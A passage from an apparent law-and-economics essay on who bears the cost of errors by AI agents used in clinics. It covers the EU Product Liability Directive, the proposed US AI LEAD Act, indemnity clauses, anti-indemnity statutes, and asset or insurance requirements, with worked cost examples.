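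Under the Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Countries may depart from this defence within limits. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits the defence, while Germany and most of the other countries it reviewed keep it. Liability under the Directive is therefore stricter than negligence but less strict than a general indemnity, which has no such defence.

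Under the Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but a developer can still recover the money from its customer. An injured patient can now sue the developer, but if a clinic with $10 million has given the developer a general indemnity, the clinic still ends up paying.

The Directive matters more when the clinic has only $3 million, because the developer must then bear the other $7 million, much as it would under residual liability. This addresses the problem of firms too poor to pay, and it gives the developer a reason to build in hidden precautions such as the $80,000 automatic check. The strength of that reason will depend largely on how many errors courts treat as defects. But the developer will also charge a higher fee, which some clinics will not pay.

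The Directive might also lead to broader indemnities, because developers now have more liability to pass on. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to review the indemnity and recourse terms in their supply, software and distribution contracts before the new rules apply.

### Late laws and unfinished proposals

EU member states had to pass national laws putting the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

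Delay in passing a new law matters because a patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Without that law, she has to rely on the old one, under which the status of software is less certain. She might have a claim against the state for her loss, but that would be a second lawsuit.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but helped claimants prove it, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It would have applied to deployers as well as developers, so it might have made both more careful. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it, with Socialists and Greens in favour and the centre-right opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist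 allies clash over AI liability rules*).

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a more far-reaching rule that would make the deployer or another "operator" of a high-risk AI system strictly liable to the injured person. Operators of other AI systems would be liable only for fault. Parliament's draft capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million and required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance.

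That limit would have weakened the clinics' incentive to take care. If we treat one euro as one dollar for simplicity, a clinic that could lose at most $2 million would save $60,000 a year in expected damages by paying $150,000 for review. Even a rich clinic would skip the review, unless it also faced unlimited liability for negligence. A cap chosen to keep insurance affordable can have the same effect on care as a lack of assets.

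In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) propose making developers strictly liable and most operators liable only for fault. Developers know the design best and can spread losses across their customers, though under the proposal they would be liable only for risks that current knowledge can predict. Li, Faure and Havu think strict liability for operators would add little unless the system is exceptionally dangerous, and could discourage useful work. A general indemnity reverses this arrangement between the firms, since the clinic bears losses even when it is not at fault and the developer bears none.

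The clinic example partly supports their view. Getting a clinic to review the agent's work is worth $150,000 a year to society, while getting Clinic C to stop using the agent is worth only $50,000. If negligence law already gets the clinic to review the work, making the clinic strictly liable adds little.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for Parliament's legal affairs committee, returned to strict liability for high-risk systems. It proposed that the injured person should claim against a single operator, who would pay her and then recover from other firms in the supply chain. The patient would not have to find out whether the model, the intake software or the clinic's settings caused the error.

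The result would depend on which firm the law made liable. If that firm were a clinic with $3 million, the patient would still be $7 million short. If it were the developer, the patient would be paid, but the clinic would lose its reason to review unless the developer could recover from the clinic. The operator's right to recover would also need protection from liability caps in the licence.

Strict liability could also discourage deployment. Blycha, Myint and colleagues warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that it will impede the use of AI agents if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the liability. They are promoting their own system for managing it, but the concern is reasonable for a clinic like B, which gains only $50,000 a year under strict liability.

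### Which contract terms courts will enforce

Many legal systems protect the injured person but let businesses divide the loss among themselves. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The Court of Appeal let the company pass the damages on to the customer under their contract. The man's widow could still recover in full, and the court held that the Act was meant to protect victims like her.

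German law is less permissive. Its courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and they generally refuse to enforce terms that make a firm pay damages when it was not at fault. A developer's standard indemnity could fail for this reason, although a clause the two sides actually negotiated would have a better chance. The parties may also choose another country's law.

The Product Liability Directive contains one rule about contracts between firms, and it favours small software suppliers. Normally a manufacturer that has paid an injured person can try to recover the money from the maker of a defective component. It cannot do so if the component is software, the supplier was a small business, and the manufacturer had agreed to give up this right. "Small" means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked companies.

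This exception upholds the parties' bargain instead of overriding it. Covington reports that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left it out, and that the German government said ordinary contract law made it unnecessary. The European Parliament and Council wanted to help small firms innovate, so the rule mainly concerns the activity level. It may reduce care, because a small supplier that will never have to repay its customer has less reason to test its software. The injured person can still sue the supplier directly. The exception does not help a clinic that has indemnified a large developer.

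In the United States, courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that most courts examine digital products feature by feature, though at least one decision treated a whole chatbot as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by creating a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Deployers would be liable in a developer's place mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

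The bill would also bar developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive the deployers' rights, dictate the forum or procedure for a dispute, or "unreasonably" restrict liability for harm under the Act or state law. Courts could not enforce terms that did so.

A cap at one year's fees looks like the kind of term the bill's sponsors had in mind. An indemnity is a harder case because it does not restrict what the developer owes the patient, but may leave the developer paying nothing in the end. A court would have to decide whether that restricts liability, and what would make the indemnity unreasonable.

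In the earlier example of shared fault, where a court put 80% of the blame on the developer, removing the cap would give the developer a reason to test. The clinic would bear only 20% of the loss, so it might take less care. With review, it would expect to pay $170,000 a year, including the cost of the review. That is 42.5% of the $400,000 yearly loss expected without review, so the clinic would keep reviewing if courts put more than 42.5% of the blame on clinics that did not. The bill would therefore improve the developer's care without reducing the clinic's only if courts treated a missing review as a serious fault.

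The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the day Durbin leaves the Senate. A senator would then have to introduce it again.

### Anti-indemnity statutes in older industries

For decades, American states have restricted indemnities in industries where large customers hire smaller contractors. Their *anti-indemnity statutes* typically stop a company from making its contractor pay for the company's own negligence, though the contractor can still promise to pay for its own.

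| Statute | What it makes void | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, construction (contracts from 2012) | A promise to cover losses caused by the other party's negligence or fault | Such a promise for injuries to the contractor's own employees |
| Trucking, in more than 40 states | A trucking firm's promise to cover a shipper's own negligence | A promise to cover the trucking firm's negligence |
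| Texas, oilfields (1973) | A promise to cover the other party's negligence | Mutual promises backed by insurance, and one-way promises backed by up to $500,000 of insurance |
| Louisiana, oilfields (1981) | A promise to cover injuries for which the other party is at fault | Indemnities for damage to property |

A similar law for AI would leave the clinic paying for its own carelessness and return the cost of the developer's carelessness to the developer. It would mainly affect care, especially the hidden testing that a fully indemnified developer has no reason to do. It might not cover errors that happen even when everyone is careful. If a developer is strictly liable for such an error but has done nothing wrong, a statute that covers only negligence would let it collect from the clinic. Louisiana's statute also covers companies that are strictly liable.

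Firms in these industries have tried to get around the statutes. Some asked contractors to add them to their insurance policies, which could achieve much the same result as an indemnity, and some states then restricted that as well. Offshore, firms have argued that federal maritime law governs their contracts, because it usually enforces the indemnities that Louisiana forbids. In *In re Larry Doiron* (2018), the Fifth Circuit used a dispute over a gas-well worker injured seven years earlier to simplify its test for deciding which law applies. It held that the contract was not maritime, so the indemnity was void.

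The effect on accidents is much harder to show. States passed their statutes in different years, so researchers could compare injury rates before and after each one, but firms were changing their insurance and safety rules at the same time. The oilfield cases are better evidence of legal costs than of safer work.

A general indemnity lets two firms avoid arguing about fault, but an anti-indemnity statute makes fault the central question. The cost of that argument matters most for small claims. If each side spent $250,000 on it, the combined $500,000 would add 5% to a $10 million loss but would exceed a $300,000 loss.

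### The case for freedom of contract

Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, argue that the law should mostly let firms choose their own terms and impose few mandatory rules. They reason that firms know their own business better than a legislature does and gain from any arrangement that lowers their joint costs. Li and colleagues accept that, under the ideal conditions of the Coase theorem, legal intervention would only add to firms' costs.

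The argument is strong when the clinics can pay. Suppose patients can recover only from the developer, and a new law voids every indemnity from a deployer. The clinics then have no reason to pay for review. If the developer cannot tell which clinics review, it has to raise each fee by $400,000 to cover the unreviewed risk, and only Clinic A will pay that.

| | Clinics that deploy | Review | Society's gain |
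|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnities allowed | A and B | Yes | $400,000 |
| All indemnities void | A | No | $200,000 |

A law meant to protect clinics would halve the agent's value, drive Clinic B out, and cut Clinic A's gain from $350,000 to $200,000. A statute that voided only the part of an indemnity covering the developer's own negligence would do less damage, because the clinic would still pay for errors its review should have caught.

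Freedom of contract also lets firms adapt the terms to the risk, which matters when a developer's customers are as different as florists and clinics. Oil companies and their contractors often agree that each will pay for injuries to its own workers, whoever was at fault. Each firm can then insure its own workers and avoid a lawsuit over who caused an injury. The Texas oilfield statute permits such mutual promises because they can benefit both sides.

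Prices can also achieve some of what a mandatory rule would. If customers understand an indemnity they are asked to give, a developer that insists on it has to charge less. Customers who want a different split of the loss can pay for it if a supplier offers one, as CoreWeave did.

Li and colleagues expect this bargaining to fail in AI when firms in the chain have different information or the victim has no contract with any of them. These are good reasons to stop a developer from passing on the cost of its own negligence, but weaker reasons to forbid a hospital with lawyers and $50 million from accepting a loss it is better placed to prevent.

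The argument fails when the clinic cannot pay what it promised, because part of the cost then falls on a patient who had no say in the contract. But cancelling the indemnity would not give the clinic more money or the patient a new claim. A better remedy for her is a claim against a firm that can pay, or a rule requiring the clinic to have the money in advance.

### Who must show that they can pay

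A *minimum asset requirement* bars a firm from an activity unless it owns assets worth at least a set amount, while a *compulsory insurance* rule requires the firm to buy liability insurance. Shavell compared the two in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005). Both rules can address all three predicted effects at once.

An asset requirement does this, but it can also block worthwhile uses. Suppose a law required clinics to have $5 million in assets, the level above which a strictly liable clinic pays for review. If all three clinics had $3 million, none could deploy the agent. Society would avoid the $100,000 yearly loss that they cause together, but it would also lose the $200,000 that Clinic A's use of the agent is worth even without review.

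The rule does more harm if the firms it excludes would have been careful. The clinics with $4 million, for example, already had a good reason to take care under negligence law, and all of them paid for review. A $5 million requirement would still exclude them for having too little money, and the $350,000 a year that their use of the agent was worth would be lost.

Texas's bonding rule moved oil production from small firms to larger ones with better environmental records. If small AI deployers also tend to be less careful than large ones, a similar requirement would mostly remove the less careful firms. It would still hurt some careful ones, such as a new clinic with good nurses and little capital. How often that would happen is an empirical question.

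Compulsory insurance lets such a clinic stay in the market, because it has to pay only the premium. Shavell finds compulsory insurance the better rule when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but moral hazard may make an asset requirement better when they cannot.

The required insurance does not have to cover the whole harm. Suppose each clinic has $3 million and must buy $3 million of insurance that pays first. After an error, the insurer and the clinic would each lose $3 million. If the insurer can see the review, the review saves the clinic $90,000 in premiums and $90,000 in expected losses, which together exceed the cost of the review.

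| Rule for clinics with $3 million | Can the insurer see the review? | Clinics that deploy | Review | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Not applicable | A, B and C | No | –$100,000 |
| $5 million in assets | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | $0 |
| $3 million of insurance | Yes | A and B | Yes | $400,000 |
| $3 million of insurance | No | A and B | No | $100,000 |
| $10 million of insurance | No | A | No | $200,000 |

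With $3 million of cover that depends on review, the clinics behave as well as clinics that could pay in full. The patient is still $4 million short after an error, so a legislature that cares about compensation as well as prevention would require more cover. If insurers cannot observe the review, requiring more cover is also better for prevention, because the higher premium drives out Clinic B.

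A compulsory insurance rule works only if insurers will sell the cover. If the available policies exclude AI errors or indemnities, the rule either bans the deployment or can be met with a policy that pays nothing when the developer makes its claim. A law could prevent the second result by specifying what the policy must cover, but insurers might then charge more or refuse to sell it.

Public rules also go out of date. In the 1980s the US government required most interstate trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of liability cover, and it did not change that minimum for the next four decades. To keep up with inflation alone, it would have had to rise to more than $2 million. A similar requirement for AI deployers would need regular revision, particularly if agents took on work where a single error could do more harm.

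The Product Liability Directive does not require insurance. It allows member states to use or set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate injured people who go unpaid because the liable firms are insolvent. Such a scheme would pay the patient, but it would make firms more careful only if their contributions depended on how safely they worked. A flat charge on every deployer would make a clinic that reviews its transcripts help pay for the errors of one that does not.
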